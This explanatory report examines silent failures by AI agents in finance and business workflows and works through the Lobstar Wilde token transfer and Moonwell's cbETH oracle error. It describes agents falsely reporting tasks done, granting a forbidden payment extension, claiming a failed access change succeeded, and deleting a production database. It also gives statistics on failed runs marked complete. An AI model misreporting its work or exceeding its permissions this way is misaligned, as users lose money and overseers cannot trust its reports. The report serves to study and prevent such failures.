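# Silent failures of AI agents in business workflows: wrong amounts, missing data and irreversible actions

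## What a silent failure is and why agents make it costly

An AI agent is an AI model that works toward a goal over several steps by making tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as "pay this account this amount". Companies use agents to pay bills, keep ledgers, update customer records and run databases. Many of the costly mistakes agents make in this work are ordinary, like a wrong amount or a missed email. A silent failure is a wrong result that raises no error, so the system and its users treat the task as done.

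Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* opens with an example in which a traveller asks a support agent to add a quiet-room request to a hotel booking. The agent looks up the booking and replies that it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty, and the traveller finds out at check-in. Anyone who read the conversation would have called it a success. Finding the failure required checking the state, which is what is true in the system at a given moment, such as balances, open invoices, past actions or, in this case, the empty field.

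### One invoice, step by step

For example, an agent handling a supplier's $1,000 invoice reads it and any related information, interprets them, fills in the tool call, sends it, and reports that it has paid.

An agent can go wrong when it reads a partial record, which is data that is missing entries, fields or history but looks complete to whoever acts on it. For example, the supplier may have sent a $200 credit note last week that the agent's email search did not return. *Claude Cowork said nobody replied. The reply was message 28* (Livain, 2026) describes one such case. Livain's agent compared open tasks with email every day, and one morning it reported that a correspondent had not answered. The answer was the last message in a thread of 28, but the search tool had returned only part of the thread. This is one user's account of one morning, but the mechanism is clear, since a shortened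 search result may give no sign that anything is missing.

Agents can make magnitude errors and unit errors when they interpret numbers. A magnitude error is a number wrong by a large factor, often a power of ten, as when an agent reads the European "1.000,00" (one thousand) as one, or loses the decimal point in 1,000.00 and gets 100,000. A unit error is a correct number read in the wrong unit, such as cents as dollars or a share count as a sum of money. The two overlap, since reading cents as dollars also makes an amount 100 times too large.

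To fill in the tool call, an agent also has to convert the amount, and the rules vary by currency and payment company. *Supported currencies*, a page in the documentation of the large payment company Stripe, tells developers to send amounts in the currency's minor unit, so 1000 means ten dollars. Yen have no smaller unit, so 10 means ten yen. The Icelandic króna no longer has decimals either, but Stripe still requires two zeros at the end for compatibility with older software. According to *Currency codes*, from another payment company, Adyen, Indonesian rupiah take no decimals there, although both Stripe and the international standard use two. A request for one million rupiah in Stripe's format would therefore be a request for a hundred million at Adyen. Adyen's interface for card terminals also doesn't use minor units, although its other interfaces do.

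The correct value for the $1,000 invoice is 100000, in cents. If the agent takes a figure that is already in cents and multiplies it by 100 again, it sends 10000000, which is a request for $100,000. The agent can also enter the wrong target, such as a supplier with a similar name or an invoice that a colleague settled yesterday.

The agent then sends the payment. If the connection drops after the bank has accepted the order, an agent that simply tries again pays twice. Finally, the agent reports the payment it meant to make, so its report will still read "invoice paid" even if the supplier was wrongly sent $100,000 or paid twice.

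### Why a wrong request passes the checks

Software between the agent and the money checks each request, but mostly for form. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* documents a feature that makes a model's output follow a JSON Schema, a template that fixes which fields a request must have and what type of value goes in each. With it, developers need not worry that the model will leave out a required field or invent an option that does not exist. This is useful, but it would not catch the invoice error, because 100000 and 10000000 are both whole numbers in the right field.

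The later checks also miss the error, because the currency code and account exist, the agent has permission to pay, and the balance covers the sum. Stripe caps US dollar charges at $999,999.99, but only because of the number of digits the field can hold. A $1,000 charge entered as $100,000 is well under that cap. To catch the error, a check needs information from outside the request, such as the invoice or the amount this supplier usually receives.

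An agent can also break a business rule silently, even when every number is right. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), Li, Ko and colleagues describe one such run in ThinkingBox, a test environment they built with Microsoft. A car insurance customer is seven days late with a $210 payment and asks for an extension. Customers of this class may have at most two such arrangements in twelve months. The agent looks up the history, finds two, and writes "2 prior arrangements" in the support ticket. Then it grants a third, closes the ticket, and tells the customer that the account "now shows 3 arrangements in the past 12 months". No tool returns an error. The billing software accepts the extension even though company policy forbids it, presumably because nobody had built the policy into the software.

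In a second run from the same work, an employee who could only read an internal admin panel asked for the right to edit it. The agent tried to grant the new access, but the tool returned an error because the employee already had access of some kind. The agent should have removed the old permission before granting the new one. Instead, it told the employee that the upgrade had gone through. The employee got no warning, so for them this was also a silent failure. A monitor on the tool log could have caught it, though the same monitor would have found nothing in the insurance case.

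### How often failure looks like success

Li and colleagues wrote 507 tasks for five invented organisations (a shop, a travel company, a car insurer, and the internal help desks of a bank and a consulting firm) and gave each agent made-up records and a simulated person to talk to. After each run, they compared the database with the state a correct run would have left. Each of 12 models tried every task 20 times, and 79,853 of the 121,680 runs failed.

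In 84.86% of the failed runs, the agent marked the task as done in its closing message and asked nothing further. In 80.88%, it did this and also changed something in the records. In 67.24%, it did both and the last tool response showed no error, so a supervisor who checked only for those signs would have passed about two-thirds of the failed runs.

These shares may not apply directly to a company's accounts department. Weaker models fail more often, so they account for more of the failures in the pool. The grading also fails a whole run for one wrong field, so the shares describe the kinds of failure but barely measure their cost: a ticket marked "solved" that should have stayed on hold counts as much as a forbidden refund.

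The log often did contain a sign of trouble. When Li and colleagues sorted failures by type, an average of 79.9% across 14 models involved a tool error, an unmet precondition or a failed lookup from which the agent did not recover. In another 10.3%, the agent had no such problem but changed the records and left them wrong. So reading tool logs can help. But an alarm on every tool error would go off far too often for anyone to keep answering it, because even the best model in the study, Claude Opus 5, averaged 1.68 tool errors per run while completing about two runs in three. An alarm only for errors the agent never repaired would be more useful, but harder to build.

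### What differs from a clerk's slip

AI agents work at a script's speed on tasks that used to need a person to read and interpret information, which changes how much damage an ordinary mistake can do. Clerks also drop decimal points, pay bills twice and overlook credit notes, and a bank executes a clerk's wrong order as readily as an agent's. Bookkeepers had ways of catching these errors long before AI agents existed. Fast, repeated errors aren't new either, since a faulty script can send a thousand wrong payments overnight.

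*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of how much faster agents work than people. With help from experts, it estimates that 94 tasks from seven companies would take people 2,420 hours, or nearly 26 hours per task. The best agent tested, running the now older Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 14 minutes per task. It scored 64.41 out of 100, so the two times are not for work of the same quality. The difference in speed still matters because an agent can repeat an error many more times before anyone notices. A clerk who misunderstands a currency rule and handles 100 invoices a day will have handled 200 by the time somebody asks a question on the second evening, while an agent may have finished the month's 2,000 before lunch.

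An agent may fail a task every time or only sometimes, and ThinkingBox results show both patterns. Claude Opus 5 passed 241 of the 507 tasks on all 20 tries and failed 106 on all 20. GPT-5.4 had nearly the same average score, but it always passed only 128 tasks and always failed 45, and its results varied on the other 334. An error that recurs every time does damage until it is fixed, but a small sample will reveal it, whereas an intermittent error can be missed in a trial run and then appear in production. The top-scoring models have been slow to improve on this. In later results from Microsoft, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67.16% of single tries, against 66.50% for Opus 5, and it also passed 241 tasks on all 20.

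The agent's own report is a weak safeguard. An unsure clerk may leave a note on the file or ask a colleague. Agents can do that too, but they often produce an answer that looks finished when they should have asked a question. Lu and colleagues report that when a purchasing problem had no feasible solution, most agent responses contained an invented "best effort" answer. The production failures they list are errors that cascade through later steps, poor subjective judgment, faulty retrieval, contradictions within a document, misread constraints and unusable formats.

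Companies that use agents can also lose a protection without noticing it. In many finance departments, one person enters a bill, another approves it and a third releases the money, so a mistake has to get past several people. The trade publication PYMNTS warns in *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) that an agent with access to email, purchasing, the ledger and payments can combine those separate controls under one identity. The warning is based on system design rather than a count of incidents, but it seems right, because an agent that enters, approves and pays a bill can carry the same misreading through all three steps.

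### Monitoring, limits and reversal

If an agent gets some share of its payments wrong, the loss depends on how many payments it makes before somebody notices, how large each error is, and how much of the money the business recovers. Each of these factors calls for a different way of containing the loss.

Monitoring shortens the time until somebody notices a failure. In accounting, its classic form is reconciliation, which means comparing two records that should agree, such as a ledger and a bank statement, and explaining each difference. The two records have to be independent, because if the agent misreads an invoice and writes the same wrong figure into the ledger and the payment, the ledger and the bank statement will still agree.

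Limits on action size cap the damage a single step can do. A hard limit blocks an action and the actor cannot override it, while a soft limit is a warning or hold that the actor can dismiss. The strictest hard limit is zero. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Make Cross-Border Payments Faster* (2026) suggests that multinational finance teams may start there, with agents that take over the manual preparation but have no authority to move money.

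How much of a loss remains depends on whether the action can be reversed. The actor can undo some actions. Others allow only a compensating action, such as a refund, which offsets the original action without erasing it. An irreversible action is one whose effect the actor cannot undo without another party's consent, or at all. The agent Lobstar Wilde sent away its whole token balance by mistake, and a coding agent deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS. In cases like these, finding the error in a good log the next morning does little to recover the loss.

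Some arithmetic shows how far a limit goes. An agent pays 2,000 invoices a month of $1,000 each, $2 million in all, and pays one in 1,000 at 100 times its amount. Each such error costs $99,000 more than the company owed, so the expected overpayment is

2,000 × 0.001 × $99,000 = 2 × $99,000 = $198,000 a month,

or nearly a tenth of the whole budget. If the errors are independent, about one month in seven will pass without any, which is long enough for a trial period to go well. They may not be independent. If the cause is a misunderstood currency rule, every invoice in that currency is wrong at once.

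A hard limit of $10,000 per payment prevents the entire $198,000 cost, since each faulty payment would be for $100,000. The limit is easy to build and doesn't require interpreting invoices. But it works only because the invoices are large and the error multiplies them by 100. A $50 invoice paid at 100 times its amount goes out as $5,000, which is under the limit. A $1,000 invoice paid at ten times its amount comes to exactly $10,000, and if the rule blocks only payments above that figure, two such errors a month cost $18,000. A limit that compares each payment with what the same supplier usually receives would catch more of these errors, but it would also delay the occasional large but genuine bill.

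If the agent pays one invoice in 200 twice, it makes ten duplicate payments a month and the company loses $10,000. The per-payment limit never triggers, because every payment is for an ordinary $1,000. A monthly cap would probably miss the duplicates too, because they raise the total by only half a percent, less than the slack most companies would leave. Reconciliation finds them easily if it matches each payment to an invoice number, but the company then has to ask up to ten suppliers for its money back. Suppliers who were paid twice have less reason to call the company than those who were paid too little.

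## Lobstar Wilde: an agent that gave away its whole balance

On 22 February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger about $300 worth of a cryptocurrency. It instead sent its entire balance of that currency, about 52.4 million tokens, and no error message appeared. Press reports valued the tokens at $250,000 to $450,000, and the stranger sold them for about $40,000. Observers thought the agent had misplaced a decimal point, while its builder blamed a crash that had erased the agent's memory of what it owned. The two explanations call for partly different checks.

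### From a $50,000 wallet to one transfer

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built the agent as a personal experiment. He used OpenClaw, software that connects a language model to a computer and to messaging apps so the model can run commands and call tools. OpenClaw was very new. According to *ASTELD* (2026), the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025, and it got its present name on 29 January 2026.

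In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash, writing as pashpashpash, says that for weeks he gave the agent no money and let it talk only to him. Then he gave it an account on X, access to trading tools, and a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together). SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* dates the launch to 20 February and says the goal was to turn the $50,000 into $1 million. HODL FM quotes Pash's post on X, "Told him make no mistakes," and that instruction seems to have been the main safeguard. SolanaFloor also reports Pash's view that developers should shape an agent's personality and motivations and avoid telling it what not to do.

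Strangers soon created LOBSTAR, a memecoin (a token that people trade mostly for the joke and the attention). They sent 5% of the supply to the agent's wallet and directed the trading fees there too. The agent fell into a routine of picking somebody begging in its replies, buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, sending them the tokens and posting something mocking about it.

On the morning of the incident, Pash found that the agent had done nothing for more than six hours. The model provider was rejecting every request because the stored conversation contained a tool name over the 200-character limit. Pash started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. Within minutes it was behaving as it had before.

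A user called "treasure David" then wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, about $310 to $320, for treatment. The agent bought roughly that much LOBSTAR to give him. It sent 52,439,283 tokens at 16:32 UTC, according to *"Uncle was pinched by a lobster" tricked out of 440,000 dollars* (Chloe, 2026).

The agent treated this as an ordinary gift. It posted that it would laugh if the uncle died the next day, and attached a record of the transaction. *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile* (Godbole, 2026) reports that the record showed a value of $441,788. Pash found out because people started tagging him. He suspected an attack and raised it with the agent, which then acknowledged the mistake. In the post, reproduced by ForkLog, the agent wrote that it had tried to send "four dollars". The request was for 4 SOL, worth about 80 times as much, so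 the post itself contained a unit error, unless the agent was joking.

*AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, attributes the loss to a misread plea. That doesn't match Pash's account, in which the agent gave money to beggars on purpose, for its own amusement, and only got the amount wrong.

### How a decimal setting changes an amount

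Blockchains store a token balance as a whole number of tiny units, much as Stripe's software handles dollars as cents. Solana's *What Does Transferring Tokens Do?*, a page of developer documentation, calls them base units. The number of decimal places is a property of each token, and the ledger keeps it in the token's "mint account", the record that defines the token. For a token with *d* decimals,

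base units = tokens × 10^*d*.

SOL has nine decimals. LOBSTAR has six, according to Cyberscope, a company that audits crypto projects, so one LOBSTAR is a million base units. Converting a stored number into a token amount requires knowing the token's decimals setting. In an example from Streamflow's *Token Amounts & BN Conversions*, 1,000,000,000 is 1 SOL at nine decimals but 1,000 USDC, a dollar-backed token, at six.

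Suppose the agent wanted to send 52,439.283 LOBSTAR, and its software applied SOL's nine decimals. The request would be for

52,439.283 × 10^9 = 52,439,283,000,000 base units.

The ledger would apply the correct six decimals and move 52,439,283 tokens, which is a thousand times too many and matches the amount that left the wallet.

According to ForkLog, an X user called Branch suggested a similar explanation, that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but misread a "raw" reply from the software it was querying. The next day, Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, gave 52,439 as the intended number without attributing it to anyone.

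Taken literally, Branch's version doesn't work for this token. A raw reply is in base units, and LOBSTAR has six decimals, so an agent that read base units as whole tokens would be off by a factor of a million. It would read 52,439 tokens as 52 billion, about 50 times all the LOBSTAR in existence. A decimal error is still plausible, because confusing LOBSTAR's decimals with SOL's would give a factor of a thousand, and an agent that trades one for the other all day could easily do that.

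### What the crash erased

Pash's explanation depends on where the agent stored its information. A language model retains nothing between calls, so the surrounding software has to supply the relevant history with each one. OpenClaw's documentation page *Memory* warns that the model "remembers" only what is on disk. At the start of every session, the software loads some files from disk that hold the agent's personality, tools and long-term notes. Everything else the agent has learned is in the running conversation.

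When a conversation gets too long for the model, OpenClaw replaces the older messages with a summary, a process it calls compaction. Before compaction, it can run a silent extra turn in which the model writes lasting notes to disk. That turn could have recorded the wallet balance, but this session crashed before it was long enough to trigger compaction. Pash tried to start compaction by hand and got the same error, because compaction needs a successful call to the model. The new session began with the files but without the conversation.

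According to Pash, the files did not mention that the wallet already held about 52 million LOBSTAR. The agent had learned this in conversation and never written it down. It recovered the routine of buying tokens and giving them away by reading the old conversations, but not the state of the wallet. After its next purchase, worth about $300, it checked the balance, saw 52 million, mistook the whole balance for the tokens it had just bought, and sent it all.

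On this account, the agent acted on a correct, up-to-date balance but no longer knew how much had been there before the purchase. The same thing could happen in an accounts department. An agent that restarts mid-month and finds $80,000 in the bank may spend it freely if the only record that $75,000 was for wages was in the lost conversation.

The release notes for version 2026.2.22 of the software, which OpenClaw (2026) published the day after the transfer, independently support Pash's account of the crash. They list a new check on the length of tool names. According to the notes, malformed names could "poison sessions" with repeated errors, which is what Pash describes, and he says he was running an older version. The only evidence for how the agent then interpreted its balance is Pash's own account.

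His account also doesn't explain why the agent accepted that $300 had bought 52 million tokens, though the lost memory explains why it didn't know about the old ones. At that rate, each token would have cost several hundred times less than the market price, or well over a thousand times less if the $441,788 figure is right. The agent had just made the purchase, and checking the price or the receipt would have exposed the problem.

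### Which explanation fits

Chloe lists the decimal error and the memory loss as two failures in one chain, and BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026) also gives both. But the two are alternative explanations for the wrong amount. If the decimals were wrong, the agent chose a sensible gift and a conversion inflated it, whereas if Pash is right, the agent chose an absurd amount and the software sent it correctly.

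The best evidence that the agent mistook its balance for its purchase is that no LOBSTAR tokens were left. Pash says every LOBSTAR token in the wallet went, SolanaFloor reports that the agent sent its entire holdings, and COIN360 describes the strangers' gift as its whole memecoin balance. An agent that makes this mistake will always empty the wallet. A decimal error would multiply the intended gift by a thousand regardless of the balance, so it would empty the wallet only if the intended gift were exactly one thousandth of the balance. If the intended gift were larger, the transfer would fail, and if it were smaller, some tokens would remain.

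The price of LOBSTAR supports the same conclusion, though it is weaker evidence. If the 52,439,283 tokens were worth $441,788, each cost about 0.84 cents and 4 SOL would have bought about 37,000. A thousandfold error would then have sent 37 million tokens and left 15 million in the wallet. If the holding was worth $250,000, the other common figure, 4 SOL would have bought about 65,000 tokens, and a thousandfold error would have requested more than the wallet held. 4 SOL would have bought the supposedly intended 52,439 tokens only if the holding was worth $310,000 to $320,000 at that moment, which is possible because the price was moving fast. But 52,439 looks as if somebody calculated it by dividing the transfer by a thousand, and ForkLog and Sikder cite no log in which the agent chose that number.

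Even if the token's price made a thousandfold error plausible, it would be remarkable for the resulting amount to match the balance exactly. If 4 SOL bought between 37,000 and 65,000 tokens, such an error could have produced any of about 28 million whole-token amounts, only one of which equaled the balance.

A decimal error could still explain the transfer if the wallet software reduced oversized requests to the available balance, because any large enough error would then empty the wallet. Pash does not describe the software doing this. Anyone could check his own account on the public ledger, which should show a purchase of tens of thousands of LOBSTAR shortly before the transfer if he is right.

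Neither account fully explains the number of tokens the agent sent. CoinMarketCap's *Lobstar price* gives a total supply of 999.76 million, and 5% of that is about 50 million, roughly 2.4 million less than the agent sent. The last purchase was far too small to make up the difference. Perhaps the strangers gave slightly more than 5%, or the agent had kept tokens from earlier purchases.

Some people on X suspected a publicity stunt. Godbole quotes one who noted that the recipient sold quickly and moved the money to a wallet that already held $50,000. There was a motive, because the story increased trading and the agent's wallet earned fees on every trade. But moving a windfall to another wallet is hardly suspicious, and nothing else in these reports suggests that the transfer was staged. Pash's explanation is unproven, but it fits the facts much better than a decimal error does.

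### What the tokens were worth

The reports give different figures for the loss, partly because they used prices from different moments. According to CoinMarketCap, LOBSTAR rose 73-fold in three days, from a low of $0.00021 on 20 February to a peak of $0.01534 on 23 February. Crypto News Australia's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User* puts the tokens at $250,000 when the agent sent them and more than $420,000 later. SolanaFloor puts them at $441,000 at the time of the transfer. The $441,788 in the agent's post may reflect a later price, because websites that display blockchain transactions often convert old transfers to dollars at the current price.

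All of these are paper values, meaning the latest price times the number of tokens. The recipient got only about $40,000, because 5% of a small token's supply is far more than the market can absorb at once. Tokens like this commonly trade against a pool that holds some of the token and some of another currency. A simple pool keeps the product of the two amounts constant. Take an invented pool with 10 million tokens and $50,000, which implies a price of half a cent. Somebody who adds 52.4 million tokens brings the total to 62.4 million, so the dollars in the pool must fall to

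10 million × $50,000 / 62.4 million ≈ $8,000.

The seller receives the other $42,000, for tokens with a paper value of $262,000. Waiting a short time might have brought the seller more, but waiting for months would not have. About four months later, the same tokens were worth about $17,000 at CoinMarketCap's price. At the price on Solana Compass' *Lobstar (Lobstar) Coin Price*, even their paper value would be about $2,000.

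The $40,000 is therefore a better measure of the damage than the figure in the headlines. Pash hadn't paid for the tokens that strangers gave the agent, and his $50,000 in SOL wasn't transferred. He writes that the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of that day, largely because of fees from people trading on the story. A company that overpays a supplier can't expect to make up its loss this way.

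### Why nobody could take the tokens back

On Solana, only the owner of a token account or a delegate the owner has approved can sign a transfer out of it. Once the tokens were in treasure David's account, neither Pash nor the agent could move them.

Solana does allow exceptions. A token's creator can set up a "permanent delegate", who may move tokens out of anyone's account, or keep the power to freeze accounts. Cyberscope's listing for LOBSTAR shows no permanent delegate, and the creators had given up the power to freeze. That reassures buyers that a stranger can't seize their tokens, but it also meant there was no authority to appeal to. Bank payments, by contrast, can sometimes be recalled. In any case, SolanaFloor reports that the recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes, after which he no longer had the tokens to return.

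### Checks that would have stopped it

A limit on each transfer would have blocked this one under both explanations, because it doesn't depend on why the amount is wrong. The agent's usual gifts were a few hundred dollars, so a hard limit of $1,000 would not have affected them. According to BlockEden.xyz, the crypto exchange Coinbase had already launched wallets for agents on 11 February, with limits per transaction and per session. Using them was optional, and Pash had his own setup.

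A dollar limit needs a reliable price, which a three-day-old memecoin may not have. Limiting each transfer to a tenth of the balance avoids that problem. But neither rule would have corrected the agent's error about what its wallet held. An agent that still treated 52 million tokens as a $300 purchase might have tried again in smaller transfers, so a cap on the total per session matters too.

Another check would compare the amount sent with the amount intended. Treasure David asked for 4 SOL, and the transfer was worth roughly 800 to 1,400 times that, depending on the valuation. This check also works under both explanations, but as with reconciliation, the two figures have to be independent. The intended amount could come from the original request or the purchase receipt, but not from the agent, because if Pash's explanation is right, the agent would have entered 52,439,283.

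Solana's TransferChecked instruction is designed to catch decimal errors. It requires the sender to state the token's decimals and compares them with the mint account before any tokens move. A request that stated nine decimals for LOBSTAR would have failed. But the check would miss an earlier error by the agent if the wallet software then filled in the correct decimals. If Pash's explanation is right, the decimals were correct, so the check would have found nothing wrong.

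A balance history kept outside the model's memory would have prevented the mistake Pash describes, though not a decimal error. Subtracting the balance before the purchase from the balance after it gives the number of tokens bought. Pash himself concludes that such a history is needed, and Chloe suggests a compulsory wallet check whenever a session restarts, which would have supplied the missing balance from before the purchase. VelvetShark's *OpenClaw memory masterclass*, a guide by one of the project's maintainers, notes that "prompts aren't enforcement," so building these checks into the wallet tool would be safer than asking the agent to remember them.

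Strangers spotted the mistake after the transfer and alerted Pash, but by then there was nothing he could do. Chloe describes a remedy that some developers are exploring, in which the agent makes small payments alone, but larger ones need a second person's signature or wait out a fixed delay. An hour's delay would have given Pash a chance to cancel this transfer if somebody had told him it was pending.

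## Moonwell: an exchange rate used as a dollar price

On 15 February 2026, the crypto lending service Moonwell began valuing a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12. The figure of 1.12 was a correct exchange rate between two cryptocurrencies, but Moonwell's software used it as a price in dollars. Nobody had hacked Moonwell, and no error message appeared. An AI model had helped write the code change that caused the mistake, but people submitted, reviewed and approved the change.

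### How the loans work

Moonwell is a lending protocol, software on a blockchain that takes deposits and makes loans by fixed rules. It can't check a borrower's income or sue anyone, so borrowers must first hand over collateral, an asset worth more than the loan that covers the debt if they don't repay. If the collateral's value falls too close to the debt, anyone may repay part of the loan and take some of the collateral at a discount, which is called liquidation. Liquidation protects the people whose deposits fund the loans, and automated programs compete to do it first because they profit from the discount.

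The software gets the collateral's value from a price feed, also called an oracle, which copies market prices onto the blockchain. An error in a token's feed affects every loan backed by that token at once.

The token in this case was cbETH. The exchange Coinbase issues it to customers who lock up ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, to help run the network. The rewards for doing so build up inside the token, so one cbETH is worth about 1.12 ETH. Its dollar price therefore takes two numbers:

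1.12 ETH per cbETH × $1,960 per ETH ≈ $2,200 per cbETH.

According to Rekt's *Moonwell*, an account by anonymous writers, a routine upgrade took effect at 18:01 UTC. It moved Moonwell's main markets to new feed software from the supplier Chainlink, so that the protocol could collect some of the profit that traders make from price updates. For cbETH, the new configuration left out the dollar price of ETH. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* quotes Moonwell's post-mortem, which says the oracle "used only the raw cbETH/ETH exchange rate". This made the cbETH price too low by a factor of 1,960, the price of ETH in dollars.

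### From a wrong price to bad debt

Suppose a borrower has deposited 10 cbETH, worth $22,000, and borrowed $12,000. At the wrong price, the collateral is valued at only $11.20, so the loan qualifies for liquidation. CoinDesk's *Moonwell's $1.12 nightmare* (2026) reports that liquidators could take one cbETH for every dollar or so of debt they repaid. A bot repays about $10 and receives all 10 cbETH, worth $22,000. The borrower still owes about $11,990 but has no collateral left and no reason to pay. The loan is now bad debt, and the protocol bears the loss.

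The bots started in the same block, or batch of transactions, in which the new price took effect. Anthias Labs, the firm that manages risk for Moonwell, counted 1,096.317 seized cbETH, which CoinDesk values at $2.44 million. A smaller group of users put up a little collateral, borrowed cbETH as if each token cost $1.12, and kept the tokens.

According to Rekt, $1,033,393 of the $1,779,044.83 in bad debt was in cbETH. People who pledge cbETH have little reason to borrow more of it, so most of that share probably came from the people who borrowed at the wrong price. If so, the smaller group caused more than half of the bad debt.

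MEXC's *Moonwell Proposes $2.68M Recovery Plan After cbETH Liquidation Incident* (2026) describes a proposal to compensate 181 borrowers who lost about $2.68 million in total. Moonwell calculated each loss as the seized collateral, at $2,200 per token, minus the debt the liquidators had repaid. It proposed to pay about $310,000 at once from its treasury and the remaining $2.37 million or so from future revenue. Adding the $2.68 million to the $1.78 million would count some money twice, because the liquidated borrowers kept what they had borrowed. The borrower in the example lost tokens worth $22,000 but can leave a debt of $11,990 unpaid, so the net loss is about $10,000.

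### Four minutes for the caps, five days for the price

Anthias Labs noticed the wrong price and cut the borrowing cap for cbETH to 0.01 within four minutes, according to Rekt. This stopped the cheap borrowing, but liquidations continued because a borrowing cap does not affect existing loans. Only a new price could stop them, and Moonwell's rules required a vote and a timelock (a compulsory wait before an approved change takes effect) to change it. Nobody could bypass these steps, which took five days in total.

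The delay gives users time to look at a price feed change and withdraw their money. Without it, anyone who can change the feed could rob every borrower instantly. But the rule required the same wait to correct an obvious error as to make a new, untested change.

Borrowers probably lost less during the delay than in the first four minutes. Rekt says the bots had taken the 1,096 tokens before the cap was lowered. At $2,200 each, those tokens account for about $2.41 million of the borrowers' losses. The recovery plan covers liquidations up to 18 February, and its larger total implies that liquidators took roughly 120 more tokens, worth about $270,000. If Rekt's timing is right, about nine-tenths of the borrowers' losses came before the cap was lowered.

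A faster repair would still have helped. Moonwell could let its risk manager restore the last voter-approved feed without a new vote. That is a much smaller power than setting any price, and a thief would gain little from it. Moonwell could also let the risk manager pause liquidations, although a pause during a real market crash would let bad loans grow. Neither power would have saved most of the tokens, because the bots acted in seconds. Preventing the loss required a check that stopped the wrong price before it took effect.

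### Why the checks passed

The change began as a pull request, a set of proposed code changes that others can inspect before the project accepts them. Rekt reports that Copilot, an AI tool from the code-hosting site GitHub, reviewed all four changed files and left four comments. Human reviewers then approved the code, and 99.1% of the votes cast by Moonwell token holders were in favour.

The code also included an automated test that the price was greater than zero. This is sensible because a broken feed may well return zero or a negative number, but 1.12 passes the test, as would any other wrong price caused by a missing multiplication. Like the format checks on a payment request, the test did not check whether a validly formed number was correct.

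The reviews and the vote were less independent than their number suggests, because everyone was looking at the same code or a description of it, and the code looked tidy. The error is hard to see in the code, where a correct configuration and a faulty one may differ only in which feed they point to, but it is obvious in the output. Protos quotes Mikko Ohtamaa of Trading Strategy, who said "there was no test case for price sanity" and that an automated test suite would catch this kind of error whoever had written the code.

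### Tracking the units

One check that would have failed is to carry the units through the formula. Each number gets a label, and the software multiplies and cancels the labels along with the numbers:

(ETH / cbETH) × (USD / ETH) = USD / cbETH.

Multiplying ETH per cbETH by dollars per ETH cancels ETH and gives dollars per cbETH, the unit a lending market needs. The faulty configuration used only the first term, so its result was in ETH per cbETH. A program that checked units would have rejected this result without any market price data. It would have caught the error even if ETH had cost one dollar and the two figures had been equal.

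Blockchains make such errors easy because they store prices, like token balances, as whole numbers without units. The unit label therefore has to come from somewhere else. If a developer mistakes a ratio for a price and labels it "USD", the check will pass. It is safer to take the label from the feed itself, since a name like cbETH/ETH already gives the unit.

Unit tracking can't catch a wrong number in the right unit. Moonwell had this problem three months earlier, in November 2025, when a feed put the value of a similar token, wrsETH, at about 1.65 million ETH, or some $5.8 billion per token. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction* reports that an attacker began borrowing against that price within 30 seconds.

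### Comparing the new price with the last one

A range check would have caught both errors. It compares each new price with the previous one and blocks the update if the change is too large. For cbETH the change was

1.12 / 2,200 − 1 ≈ −99.95%.

Even a limit as loose as 50% would have stopped that. Setting a limit for ordinary price updates is harder, because crypto prices can fall by large amounts in a day. If the feed rejects a real crash, the protocol keeps lending against values that no longer exist. But a loose limit lets through smaller errors, which can also be expensive. *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations* (Miller, 2026) describes an error at another lending protocol, Aave, that undervalued a token by only 2.85%. It set off about $26 million in liquidations because many borrowers were close to their limits. The faulty component was itself a kind of range check,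 designed to cap how fast a token's exchange rate could rise.

When a project replaces one feed with another, it can use a much tighter limit. The old and new feeds should give the same price for the same token at the same moment, even when the market is moving, so a tolerance of 1% is reasonable. Moonwell could have put this comparison inside the upgrade, so that the whole change failed if the two prices differed by more than that. No bot would then have used the wrong price, and the five-day wait would have delayed only a second attempt at a routine improvement.

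Neither check covers every pricing problem. In the market crash of 10 October 2025, Moonwell's feeds differed from the prices on exchanges, and an attacker exploited the gap. Fechuky's *Remediation of Bad Debt From 10/10 Using Reserves* asked Moonwell's voters to approve covering the resulting $1.7 million of bad debt, and they did. In August 2026 an attacker pushed up the price of a thinly traded token and borrowed against it. *Moonwell's latest $9M attack marks four incidents in a year* (Harrison, 2026) puts that loss at almost $9 million. The inflated price was a real market price in dollars, so limits on borrowing against the token would have been more useful than a more accurate price feed.

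### What the AI model did

The note attached to the code change named Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, as co-author. That line spread quickly online. The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), another AI-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, says the model co-authored faulty code. A human contributor submitted the code, and the model had no power to put it into effect, so this was not a case of an agent acting alone.

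A co-author line doesn't show who wrote which part. Rekt lists the model's contributions as a fix to how the code validated numbers, a way to avoid repeating a setup step, the removal of an unused import, and the test for a positive price. The choice of feed for cbETH is not on the list. Rekt still concludes that the AI made the error. The model may have written the faulty configuration too, but Rekt's evidence doesn't establish that. The list supports only that the model worked on this change, added a test of the price, and did not flag that the price was wrong. Copilot and the human reviewers also worked on the change and did not flag the price.

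Krum Pashov, the security auditor who drew attention to the co-author line, later softened his criticism. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that he said even senior developers could have made the same mistake, and faulted the project for not testing enough. Ohtamaa gave the same pull request to Claude and asked which oracle address was incorrect and why it made the ETH rate wrong. A correct answer would be little evidence of how Claude performs in an ordinary review, because Ohtamaa had already told it that there was an error and roughly where it was.

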